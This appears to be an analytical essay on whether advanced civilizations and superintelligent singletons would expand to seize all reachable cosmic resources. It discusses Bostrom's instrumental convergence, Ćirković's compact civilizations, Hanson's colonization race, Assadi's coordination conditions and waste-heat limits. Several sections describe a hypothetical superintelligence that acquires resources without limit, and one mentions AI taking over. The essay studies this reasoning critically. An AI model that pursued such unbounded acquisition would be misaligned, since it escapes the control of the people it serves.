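The first probe takes a small share of an agent's resources only if the agent already has a lot of them. A key question in *Space races* is whether a civilization could rationally use up much of what it has on expansion. A singleton can avoid using most of those resources. Hanson's colonists put their resources into the next launch because rivals will otherwise overtake them, but a singleton can send one slow probe, wait, and send another if the first fails. Waiting does put some distant galaxies out of reach, because the universe is expanding, but within the Milky Way a delay of a thousand years hardly matters. The premise that expansion takes almost no resources is therefore more plausible for an agent without competitors.

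Bostrom concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would give a singleton a reason to acquire resources without limit. It would probably send probes in all directions, and its territory would grow as a rough sphere at some fraction of the speed of light. Growth would end only when the accelerating expansion of the universe had put all remaining resources out of reach.

### Three agents that seem to need very little

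Bostrom tests the argument on agents that appear to have no use for distant stars.

The first cares only about what happens on its home planet. Bostrom argues that it would still harvest the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways to use the planet's resources, and it could keep strengthening the planet's defences. Each improvement would help less than the one before, but resources would also keep getting easier to acquire, so the process might never end.

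This argument is stronger for nearby stars than for remote galaxies. A computer in a galaxy a billion light years away cannot help the planet until its results arrive. A probe needs more than a billion years to get there, and the signal needs at least another billion to return. By then the planet may have solved the problem or ceased to exist. Distant defences could help by stopping a threat before it came close, but only if such a threat exists.

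The second agent has the goal of making 32 paperclips. (The version in Bostrom's book, as *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it, asks for ten.) After making them, the agent cannot be absolutely certain that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it can use more resources to check, and then to check the checking. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at one in 1,000 and each round of tests cuts it by nine-tenths. After ten rounds, the chance is one in ten trillion. An eleventh round would reduce it further, and because the agent has no other goal, it continues.

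Bostrom makes this case on the condition that acquiring the resources has no relevant drawback for the agent. Even a tiny drawback changes the result. If each round of tests were as bad for the agent as one chance in a billion of failure, it would stop after six rounds. An agent that cares only about 32 paperclips has no other use for its energy, so any drawback would have to come from some risk to the paperclips. A civilization probably cares about many things, and even a faint preference for leaving other worlds alone would outweigh a benefit of one part in ten trillion.

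The third agent discounts the future by a fixed percentage a year, so it values a benefit less the later it arrives. This discount grows exponentially, but the speed of light limits an agent's resources to growing as a power of the elapsed time, which is much slower in the long run. It therefore seems that expansion will eventually stop being worthwhile.

Bostrom replies that the discount shrinks the costs along with the benefits. Let a probe launched at time *t* cost *c* at launch and bring in resources worth *B* after a delay *d*, and let *r* be the discount rate. The value of that launch, as the agent sees it today, is

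exp(−rt) × (B × exp(−rd) − c).

The launch date appears only in the first factor, which is always positive. So if launching a probe is worthwhile today, launching a similar one 100 million years from now will be too.

This shows that a discounting agent that has begun to expand would have no reason to stop later, but whether it begins depends on the delay *d* inside the brackets. Suppose that the agent discounts by 1 per cent a year and that a probe brings in a million times the resources used to send it. If the new resources arrive after 1,000 years, they are worth 45 times those used, and the agent launches the probe. If they arrive after 2,000 years, they are worth about a five-hundredth of those used, and it does not. Delays of this length are realistic. In Freitas's design, a seed works for 1,000 years after landing before it launches its first new starship. An agent with a discount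 rate like those of human investors might never start, however long it lasted.

### Reasons to hold back

Bostrom himself lists reasons why a superintelligent singleton might decline to develop a technology. He has technology in general in mind, but self-replicating probes are an obvious case:

- It foresees no use for the technology.
- The technology costs too much for the good it would do. This includes the case of an agent that discounts the future so steeply that it hardly invests at all.
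- One of its final values forbids the technology. A civilization might, for example, regard untouched worlds as sacred.
- It is not certain that it will remain stable. A world government might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier, or that would make its collapse more dangerous if it did fall apart.
- It has bound itself by an earlier commitment, which still holds even though breaking it would now be convenient.

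He also notes that a singleton would lack one present-day reason to develop technology, because it would face no arms races. States often build weapons because their rivals are building them, even when they would rather do without.

If Bostrom is right that matter has many uses and that probes require few resources, the first two reasons will seldom apply to patient agents. A value that forbids expansion, or a binding commitment against it, would stop expansion completely, but only for agents that have one. For example, states might agree to form a world government only on condition that nobody leaves the solar system.

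Concern for stability could affect many more agents. Whoever controls a self-replicating probe can build an industrial base far from home, which would help in a rebellion, and distant colonies might stop obeying even if nobody had planned to rebel. This risk matters most to agents with modest goals. The singleton with 20 planets could gain at most about one part in a million by expanding. If sending out probes carried one chance in 100,000 of losing everything it had achieved, the expected loss would be ten times the greatest possible gain. A singleton that wanted as many lives as possible might accept the same risk to gain four billion galaxies.

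The argument therefore extends to every modest goal only if probes pose a tiny danger as well as requiring few resources, and Bostrom does not estimate that danger.

He limits his conclusion to an agent that has no peers and can expand easily. For an agent that lacks the technology, acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort. A latecomer may have nothing left to colonize if other agents of similar power have already claimed everything within reach. An agent that only suspects others exist faces strategic questions that he says "we do not currently fully comprehend". It might claim territory quickly, or stay quiet to avoid a fight. It might even suspect that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, in which case its best course would depend on what kind of simulation it thought it was in.

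This caveat matters for Olson's use of the argument because his models contain many expanding civilizations, and an agent that dominates its own civilization can still have peers elsewhere. Bostrom's caution about rivals would apply to a singleton unless it could be confident that it was alone. Its situation would also begin to resemble competition, which the argument was not supposed to depend on.

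### From reasons to behaviour

*Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares instrumental goals to refuelling, since drivers have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel at some point. The comparison supports the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek some resources. It doesn't show that they will seek all the resources they can get, because drivers stop filling up once they have enough fuel. Bostrom needs two further claims to reach that conclusion, that extra resources take almost nothing to acquire and that they always bring some benefit.

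Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, states his argument as a conditional: if you want to play good chess, and more resources would improve your play, then you should try to get them. This is hard to deny, but it leaves open when more resources improve play, and by how much. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. If any increase counts, however small, then an eleventh round of tests promotes the goal of making 32 paperclips. The agent then has a reason to run the tests, but if it had anything else to do, that reason would be far too weak for us to predict that it would run them.

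Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives a more formal definition of the thesis. It divides all possible strategies into two groups, such as those that acquire as many resources as possible and those that do not. Acquisition is convergent if, for most goals with a compact description, the best strategy is probably in the first group. Formal theorems have since addressed how common such goals are, though critics dispute what the theorems prove. In any case, we cannot learn which goals dominant agents actually have by counting possible goals.

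Most describable goals could favour unlimited acquisition even if few actual singletons have such goals. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 describable goals favour it. Suppose also that singletons usually arise from treaties between states that fear one another, and that these treaties usually forbid independent bases in space. Nearly all singletons could then have one of the other ten goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists the goal of using as few resources as possible among "pathological cases". That goal may well be rare among all describable goals, but a civilization could choose it on purpose. Bostrom's thesis therefore needs a further premise, about how dominant agents come to have their goals, before it can support a claim about what civilizations do.

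The argument also assumes that the agent pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro explains why an intelligent machine would tend to do so. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and use up its resources without being better off, and a rival could charge it for each leg of the journey. Agents with such preferences lose out in markets and natural selection, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to look for all its weaknesses before a competitor exploits them.

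A singleton has no competitors to exploit its inconsistencies. Bostrom remarks that agents who do not expect to meet a clever bookmaker lose little by having some incoherent beliefs, and save the effort of correcting them. A world republic might be in this position for a very long time. It could fund probes in one century and ban them in the next, or never decide whether to send them. The argument that resources serve almost any goal is more convincing for a machine with one explicit goal than for a government that has to satisfy billions of citizens, although Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes both.

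Bostrom describes instrumental convergence as one of at least three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. Another is to find out what its designers intended and whether they were skilled enough to achieve it. A third, if the agent began as a copy of a human mind, is to start from human motives. We can't study the designers of an alien agent or the mind it may have been copied from, so Olson's claim has to rely on convergence. We may still know a little about the builders. Bostrom thinks evolved aliens could well care about things like food, injury, reproduction and their young, and perhaps about loyalty and reputation if they were social. If they passed some of these concerns on to the agents that came to dominate their civilizations, those agents' goals would be far from a random sample of all possible goals.

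## The case that advanced civilizations stay compact

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, doubts that the concerns of evolved creatures would last long in the minds that succeed them. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he argues that most motives for expansion disappear once minds run on machines. He thinks an advanced civilization is more likely to make better use of the resources it has than to gather more.

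He compares two models, which he admits are both extreme. The "empire-state" treats limits to growth as obstacles to overcome and spreads from star to star indefinitely. The "city-state" treats the limits as fixed and even imposes some on itself. It is a *compact civilization*, one that does not expand but tries to get more out of the resources of its own planetary system, especially more computation.

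Ćirković expects a compact civilization to keep watch on the galaxy with large telescopes and tiny probes, much as the cities of ancient Greece kept agents and scouts abroad. He also thinks it might bring resources home from nearby planetary systems, and that machines might exploit distant resources where nobody lives. This brings him closer to Olson, who defined ambition by access to resources. A civilization that sent machines to strip a thousand neighbouring systems and ship the resources home could still live in a small region, but it would be ambitious in Olson's sense. Staying compact is therefore an alternative to maximizing resources only if the civilization also limits how much it takes.

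### Motives that natural selection supplied

Living things spread into every habitat they can use because those that did so left more descendants. Ćirković sees the human urge to settle new land as partly a product of this process, like the wish for many children. A mind that runs on a computer has no genes to pass on, can copy itself whenever it likes, and needs no territory to feed a family. He concludes that anyone who explains past human expansion by natural selection should expect the urge to fade when selection no longer shapes minds. He complains that many futurists instead imagine "new means toward old ends".

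Ćirković also suggests that the old motives could give way to the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, which the historian of science Steven Dick proposed as the central force in cultural evolution. Ćirković adds that a civilization might measure its success by how easily it can shape its surroundings to its wishes. Perfectionists would then prefer to work on a simulated world, which can be whatever its inhabitants want, because physical matter always resists to some extent.

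This is a good answer to people who expect expansion simply because "life spreads", but it does little to weaken Bostrom's argument, which never relied on biological drives. Lane applies similar reasoning to extraterrestrials in *Self-Preservation and Information*. More resources would also serve the motives that Ćirković proposes. A civilization whose main goal is to become more intelligent can use more computers, and running a simulated world takes energy. Greater efficiency also makes distant resources more valuable. If engineers learn to do ten times as much computation with each joule, every unused star could support ten times as much computation.

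Ćirković's argument therefore requires the new minds to have goals that modest resources almost fully satisfy. Losing the old drives does not guarantee such goals. It also does not end selection, because digital minds that copy themselves often and pass on that habit will come to outnumber the rest unless something limits copying.

### Delay, and the energy still unused at home

Ćirković next argues that a civilization becomes less efficient beyond a certain size, because signals take longer to cross it, its links can carry only so much information, and noise corrupts some of that information. A radio signal could cover the diameter of the Earth in 0.04 seconds, but it takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A mind that thought a million times faster than we do would experience over eight million years between sending a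 message to that star and receiving a reply.

This is a strong reason to keep a single mind, or a closely cooperating society, in one place, but a weaker reason to leave other stars alone, because many uses of a star require little communication. If a civilization wants as many happy lives as possible, the people living them don't have to exchange messages. Machines mining a distant system can also take a thousand years to make each delivery.

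He also argues that a civilization could get far more energy at home than its star emits as light. Fusion converts less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and he estimates that a civilization could extract at least ten times as much using the gravity of a dead star. If a civilization could convert a tenth of the Sun's mass into energy, it could match the Sun's present output for about 1.5 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. Ćirković quotes the astronomer Martin Beech, who expected civilizations able to engineer their own star to explore others by choice rather than necessity.

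The estimate is reasonable for black holes and neutron stars but not for white dwarfs, which Ćirković also lists. The Sun will become a white dwarf, and matter falling onto one releases only about 0.01 per cent of its mass as energy, much less than fusion does. To get that much energy, a civilization at a Sun-like star would have to make a black hole or move to one. Even then, a large reserve at home would only remove the need for other stars. Bostrom's singleton expands because more resources would be useful to it, even if it isn't running short.

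Ćirković's remaining arguments are about the drawbacks of empire. He thinks that Spain and Portugal lost more than they gained from their colonies, and that conquest would require far more resources if rivals or inhabitants resisted at the destination. He adds that colonists would endanger any life they found, and that a state with forces large enough to seize other worlds could also use those forces against its own citizens. He calls Hanson's race through the stars "almost a *reductio ad absurdum*" of expansion, and since we can already foresee it, he expects advanced civilizations to choose another path early. But foresight helps only if the competitors can restrain one another, because anyone who holds back alone loses to those who keep expanding.

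### Recent arguments about cost and control

*The Fermi Paradox* (2026), a self-published reassessment of "expansionist premises", treats expansion as a policy that a civilization adopts only if it does well by that civilization's own standards. Expansion would be a bad policy for a civilization that values continuity and control, because its colonies would be too far away to supervise and would develop their own aims. They would in effect be independent successors. The essay accepts that a civilization that values proliferation for its own sake might welcome that outcome.

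It also estimates that sending a ship of one trillion kilograms to another star at 1 per cent of light speed would take on the order of 10²⁴ joules, or thousands of years of present human energy use. That would rule out the journey for us, but not for a civilization with a Dyson swarm, since the Sun emits that much energy in roughly a hundredth of a second.

The ship's size also matters. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint by the independent researcher Ivliev (2026), considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at the same speed. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about what a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth would receive in nine hours. Launching one a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Accelerating the probes would take less than a billionth of a planet-sized energy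 budget.

Ivliev was responding partly to the astrophysicist Sergey Popov. In Ivliev's account, Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand complex strategic decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no point in crossing the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees about prestige, but he thinks that a rational AI could want backups in case a catastrophe destroyed everything at home. He writes the condition as

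pV > c,

where *p* is the chance per billion years of such a catastrophe, *V* is the value the civilization places on its survival, and *c* is the cost of the backups. Since *c* is so small, even a slight risk at home would justify them.

The condition leaves out any danger from the backups themselves. *The Fermi Paradox* warns that each offshoot could turn hostile or experiment recklessly, and the astronomer Frank Drake lists fear of attack by former colonies among the possible reasons for not founding any. If *q* is the chance per billion years that an offshoot destroys its founders, the condition becomes

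(p − q)V > c.

When *c* is close to zero, the decision depends on whether home is more dangerous than the offshoots. An archive that only stores information would be much safer than a colony that could build weapons.

Ivliev's reply makes it hard to believe that every advanced civilization would stay entirely at home, but it does not support the claim that they would maximize their resources. If each backup has a one in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that ten backups all fail is one in 100 billion billion, so an eleventh adds almost no protection. Ivliev expects small, slow and closely controlled expansion that uses few resources.

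### Do aggressive civilizations destroy themselves first?

While the arguments so far concern what an advanced civilization would choose, the astronomers Hanson set out to answer asked which civilizations survive long enough to choose. Sagan and Newman thought that violence destroys civilizations before they leave home, and Papagiannis thought that unending material growth does. If either view is right, selection favours restraint before Hanson's race to the frontier begins.

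Sagan and Newman had further reasons to expect slow expansion. According to Ivliev, they thought uncontrolled self-replicating probes could become a dangerous infection of the galaxy, and that advanced civilizations might avoid building them. In *Xenology*, Brin reports that they also suggested truly advanced cultures would keep their populations from growing, and he accuses them of making "excuses for extraterrestrials". Drake describes a model they published in 1981, in which colonization spreads through the galaxy much as a gas diffuses. The edge of the settled region moves far more slowly than the ships, and filling the galaxy takes about as long as the galaxy has existed. Hanson's argument applies here too, because a model of the average colonist can miss a few lineages that inherit a habit of moving on quickly.

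The claim that violent societies destroy themselves is plausible, but violence is a different trait from the desire to expand, and a society could have either one without the other. A peaceful society, for example, could want every star in the galaxy, perhaps to create as many happy lives as possible. Papagiannis's claim is more relevant because it is about growth itself.

Even a severe filter may let some acquisitive civilizations through. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 civilizations want to grow and 100 are restrained. If 99 per cent of the first group destroy themselves and all of the second survive, 100 restrained civilizations remain alongside nine that want to grow. Those nine could still take most of the resources. Their chances of survival would also improve once they had settled several stars, because a war or famine on one planet could no longer kill everyone.

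### Growth that cannot last

Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, explain in more detail how growth could be self-defeating. A society cannot keep using resources faster than they become available, and Earth has a fixed mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Exponential growth in consumption must therefore end, either because the society slows down or because it exhausts its supplies and collapses. They cite Easter Island as a case of collapse, though archaeologists dispute that account. They give the !Kung San of the Kalahari as an example of intelligent people who do not expand exponentially. They argue by analogy with human history and do not model an alien civilization mathematically.

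Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate one of the limits. Nearly all the energy a civilization uses ends up as heat, so growing energy use would eventually overheat the planet even if nobody burned fossil fuels. They estimate the warming as

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

Here *T₀* is the surface temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin for Earth, and Δ*T* is the rise from waste heat. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre of surface, *A* is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3, and *S* is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre.

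Human energy use releases only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam assume that a 2 per cent rise in absolute temperature, or about 6°C, would be enough to threaten a collapse of biodiversity. A rise of 15 per cent, or about 43°C, could cause the planet to begin losing its water. The table applies their formula to growth in energy use from today's level and adds two limits beyond Earth.

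| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth about 6°C warmer | 490 | 620 | 310 |
| Earth about 43°C warmer | 4,400 | 840 | 420 |
| Entire output of the Sun | 19 trillion | 3,070 | 1,540 |
| Output of 250 billion Suns | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5,710 | 2,870 |

Better technology would not delay the first two dates much. At 1 per cent growth, cutting waste heat by 90 per cent would delay them by about 230 years. Solar panels on the ground add less heat than nuclear power does, because much of the light they collect would have warmed the planet anyway, but they still absorb some light that the ground would have reflected.

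Balbi and Lingam also express the limit on a continuous version of Kardashev's scale, where humanity stands at about 0.73. They conclude that a civilization confined to an Earth-like planet could reach only 0.85 to 0.9. This range looks too low, because even at 0.9, waste heat would be about 2 watts per square metre, which by their own formula would warm Earth by only 0.6°C. The 43°C threshold corresponds to about 1.1 on the scale.

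They see three possible outcomes: extinction, an end to growth, or moving energy use into space, where a civilization could radiate its heat from a much larger area. Reaching other stars with chemical rockets takes around 100,000 years, far too long to relieve a planet that overheats within a thousand, but the civilization would only have to move its industry elsewhere in its own system. Waste heat is therefore a reason to leave a planet as well as a reason to stop growing. It doesn't help us choose between Ćirković's view and Olson's, because Ćirković's compact civilizations already use all the energy of their home system.

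The last row of the table shows why exponential growth must stop even for a civilization that expands. At 1 per cent a year, it would need the whole galaxy in less than 6,000 years, while light takes about 100,000 years to cross the disk. But neither of Olson's routes requires such growth. Hanson's frontier moves at a steady speed, and the colonies at its edge only replace themselves on average. Haqq-Misra and Baum quote the astronomer Michael Hart, who imagined a frontier moving at a tenth of the speed of light and crossing most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. In both cases, the settled volume grows with the cube of time, not exponentially.

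Haqq-Misra and Baum also count this as fast growth, and grant that slower-growing civilizations could still colonize space. Such civilizations would have to spread very slowly to leave the galaxy unfilled. If one had started five billion years ago and still not covered 100,000 light years, its frontier would have advanced at an average of less than 6 kilometres per second, about a third of the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft. The colonists would have to pause for very long periods or stop altogether, because slow ships alone would not explain such a low average.

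Haqq-Misra and Baum also allow for a civilization that fills the galaxy and then collapses. But exhausting one system does not stop colonists who have already left it, and the colonists in Hanson's model routinely exhaust the resources they can use. Collapse reliably prevents expansion only if it happens before the first colonies succeed.

### Burnout and awakening

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a reason why collapse might come that early. They start from work on cities by the physicist Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents and economic output rise faster than population. These quantities vary roughly as *N*^β, where *N* is population and β is about 1.2. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.3 times as much. The explanation they propose is that people in larger cities have more contacts with one another.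 Their equation for growth is

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N,

where *Y₀* sets how many resources a population of a given size commands, *R* is what it takes to maintain one person, and *E* is what it takes to add one.

If β is greater than 1, gains eventually exceed upkeep by a growing margin, and the equation predicts an infinite population at a definite date. Real resources run out before then, so the city collapses unless an innovation changes the conditions of growth and postpones the collapse. The time before the next crisis is roughly proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1). With β at 1.2, a population a thousand times larger has only a quarter as long to find the next innovation.

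Wong and Bartlett conjecture that a planet connected by the internet behaves like one enormous city. In their account, crises eventually come faster than anyone can innovate, and a single innovation that arrives too late is enough to cause a collapse. They call this collapse "asymptotic burnout". New sources of energy only postpone it, because demand keeps growing towards infinity.

They claim that when β is below 2, a civilization could in theory continue forever by meeting every deadline, because the intervals add up to an infinite time. That is true if, for example, the population grows by the same number of people each cycle. But if the population doubles each cycle, each interval is 13 per cent shorter than the one before, and a first interval of 100 years leads to a total of only about 770 years. How much time a civilization has therefore depends heavily on how its population is assumed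 to grow from one cycle to the next, which the observed exponent does not determine.

The argument is weakest when it moves from cities to planets. The equation predicts that population growth will accelerate, but Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that human population growth is slowing, even as people become better connected. If contact between people drives the process, distance could also interrupt it. Colonies that wait years for each other's messages cannot function as a single city, so the delay makes a large civilization inefficient but could also keep it from burning out as a whole.

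Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilization can escape burnout by understanding its own trajectory soon enough and putting stability and well-being ahead of growth. They call this change a "homeostatic awakening" and expect that such a civilization would no longer aim for cosmic expansion. But a civilization devoted to stability might still want a few settlements elsewhere as insurance, for the reasons Ivliev gives.

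They conclude that civilizations either collapse or turn away from expansion. That would explain why we see no sign of other civilizations only if very few escaped both outcomes by settling other stars first. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) accepts that some civilizations could stay at home for sociological reasons, but denies that most could. Even if most did, the rest could still expand. However, Gros notes in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* that a civilization dedicated to expansion at one time need not remain so forever.

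## Can agreement or control end the competition?

Olson doubts that a civilization can hold all its members to a decision not to expand. He argues that staying at home requires every participant to agree, while expansion requires only "a single, isolated decision" to launch one fast spacecraft that can copy itself. The group that launches it does not need to be large or powerful, and it does not need a rival to motivate it.

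### One launch is enough

If 1,000 independent groups can each build a probe, and each has a 1 per cent chance of ever launching one, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The civilization therefore almost certainly expands, even though on average 990 of the groups never launch a probe.

The result changes a great deal if fewer groups can launch, if someone stops them, or if they do not decide independently:

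| Situation | Chance that no probe gets away |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent groups, each with a 1% chance of launching | 0.004% |
| 10 such groups | 90% |
| 1,000 such groups, with an authority that stops 99% of launches | 90% |
| 1,000 such groups, with an authority that stops 99.9% of launches | 99% |
| 1,000 groups with a common culture, which has a 10% chance of tolerating expansion | 90% |

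In the last row, each group has a 10 per cent chance of launching if the culture tolerates expansion and no chance if it doesn't. The average chance per group is therefore still 1 per cent, but the groups now tend to make the same choice. If many civilizations were like this, about one in ten would expand and the rest would stay at home. That would support the claim that some civilizations expand, but not that most do.

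The number of groups that can launch fast probes depends on how many control the energy needed, which might be one or a million.

An authority also has to keep stopping launches for as long as the civilization lasts. Suppose each group has a 1 per cent chance of launching every century, rather than a 1 per cent chance overall. An authority that stops 99.9 per cent of launches then has a 99 per cent chance of preventing every escape in the first century, but only a 37 per cent chance over 100 centuries and practically no chance over a million years. To succeed indefinitely, it must keep reducing the risk. If the risk that a probe escapes starts at 1 per cent per century and halves every century, the chance that none ever escapes is about 98 per cent.

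Olson's argument shows how easily expansion could start, though not that whoever leaves will want everything within reach.

### Competition that nobody chose

Competition can also change the lives of people who would rather not compete. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He doesn't assume that such a future would be bad.

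His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced, so most people would probably have voted against the change if they could.

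Modern societies seem to have escaped this kind of pressure. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He gives two reasons why this freedom may not last. First, if there is a limit to how much wealth people can extract from fixed resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to one stage before the next begins. If technology stops improving, as Hanson assumes in his model of colonists, selection will have enough time to spread them.

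The first reason requires populations to keep growing, but human birth rates have been falling. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi mentions the argument that groups with very high fertility, such as the Amish, will eventually make up much of the population. He considers the question open and recommends a paper that disputes the argument. The argument is easier to make for digital minds, since they can copy themselves.

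Another version of the argument is directly about resources. Berezin (2019) claims in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* that if some agents suspend their growth for safety, others will exploit the pause. This is a serious problem for agents whose neighbours could use the extra resources to conquer them. An agent that can defend itself with few resources loses only the chance to take resources it had decided to leave.

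### Three ways out

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but have unwanted results.
- Strong coordination among many actors could achieve the same without a government above them.
- A strong advantage for defenders could let each community ignore its competitors.

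He argues that if all three are absent, nothing can prevent an evolutionary future. Its probability, P(E), therefore has a lower bound:

P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C).

*G* stands for a world government, *C* for strong coordination and *D* for a strong defensive advantage. The vertical bar means "given that". Assadi wants to show how confident someone must be about the future to dismiss the possibility. He does not estimate any of these probabilities.

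For illustration, suppose that each condition has a 60 per cent chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent, each chance would have to fall to about 21 per cent. The true probability could be higher than the bound, because a world government might let competition continue. The calculation assumes that humanity survives and that uncontrolled AI does not take over first.

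An evolutionary future can lack ambitious civilizations, but one of the two that Assadi imagines has them. He bases that future on Hanson's race through space, in which settlers who want only to multiply and claim more territory may gradually win.

### A government that lasts

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could stop evolution from eliminating everything people value. The policy would have to change which traits bring success, so that minds that spend time on things such as art or friendship would not lose out to minds that only work. In practice, only a singleton could enforce such a policy.

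A world government could also enforce claims to empty stars, which Hanson's race assumes nobody can do. In Hear This Idea's interview, Assadi suggests that such a government could allot each group a certain amount of space, tax it, and take the space back if the group did not pay. But he points out that policing space is different from governing the Earth, and says he has little insight into how the policing would work.

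History gives mixed evidence on whether such a government will arise. Life has developed from single cells to animals that live in groups, and human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers. If this trend continued, it would lead to a single world state. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a government that lasted a million years would last for only about a thousandth of the billion years or so that Earth may remain habitable.

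To last longer, it would have to stop its own values from changing. Assadi draws here on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people can. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because written records preserve only part of what their writers meant. An AGI would not have to age or die. It could store detailed records of values in many places, correct copying errors and protect the computers that hold them. If its goals drifted, its operators might be able to restore an earlier version.

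Copying can protect information for a very long time. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding values, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being damaged in a given year, and repairs damaged copies every year from an intact one. The chance of losing all five in the same year is one in a million billion, so the chance of losing them within a billion years is about one in a million.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a design flaw or a successful coup could affect all of them at once. The institution must also be able to enforce the values it preserves. Assadi mentions Hanson's worry that a world government would "rot" without competitors to keep it efficient. The economist Bryan Caplan fears nearly the opposite, that a global totalitarian state could be very stable because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Competition may return after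 a long interval if Hanson is right, or never if Caplan is.

Lock-in would preserve whatever values the institution had at the start. These might include a ban on leaving the home system or a duty to fill the universe with happy people. In the second case, lock-in would end the competition within the civilization and make its expansion more reliable.

### Agreement without a government

People sometimes protect a shared resource without an authority over them. Assadi takes an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited licences and divided the water into numbered locations. They drew lots for the locations, and then each fisher moved to the next one every day. They could enforce these rules themselves because anyone who cheated took another fisher's place, and that fisher would be there to object.

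A ban on interstellar probes would be harder to enforce in this way. A launch displaces nobody, and the people who might one day want those distant stars may not exist yet. The ban would also have to work perfectly, because a single self-replicating probe could start the expansion that the ban was supposed to prevent. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could succeed even if a few producers cheated, because the damage depended on total emissions.

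Even rational parties who would all benefit from an agreement can fail to reach or keep one. Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who explained wars between rational states partly by their inability to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed territory. But the territory would make that country stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

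One proposal is that each party to a treaty deposit money, which it loses if it breaks the rules. This might restrain a state that plans to stay where it is, but a group that intends to leave forever has less to fear because it may have no further use for the money. Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreement. If these robots guarded every launch site, they could stop a departure instead of punishing it afterwards.

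Coordination would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Assadi notes that many political disputes are about facts, such as how a tax affects employment, so better knowledge might reduce disagreement. Moral views might also converge, although he doubts this in his interview with Hear This Idea. Convergence would make the groups' decisions about launching more alike, as in the last row of the table, but they might all agree that expansion is good.

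Prosperity might also reduce rivalry. Someone with $1,000 might accept a 40 per cent risk of death for a 60 per cent chance of doubling it, but a billionaire would benefit much less from doubling their money. Assadi points out that this depends on how modern humans value money, and that their successors may value it differently.

### Safe behind strong defences

A strong defensive advantage would let a community live as it liked without anyone else's agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them. Assadi suggests that the Andamanese, in the Indian Ocean, may be an example. The expansion of the universe could protect groups of galaxies in a similar way, because in tens of billions of years they will be too far apart for anything to travel between them.

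This protects a compact civilization from conquest, but it does not keep others from claiming stars that nobody holds. Hanson's race works better if defence is easy, because whoever reaches a star first can keep it. An advantage for defenders would weaken the claim that *most* civilizations become ambitious, since unambitious ones could survive without competing, but it would do little to weaken the claim that ambitious civilizations end up with most of the *resources*.

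Assadi describes a possible exception in which a group with peaceful or artistic aims competes hard for territory at first, then pursues those aims once its borders are safe. But its members would have to give up comforts now for benefits far in the future, and he is unsure they would. They would also have to keep their original aims through a long period of competition.

The same problem could return whenever two civilizations from different planets meet. Finnveden raised this point with Assadi, who set it aside to keep his paper manageable.

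### Would competition make machines acquisitive?

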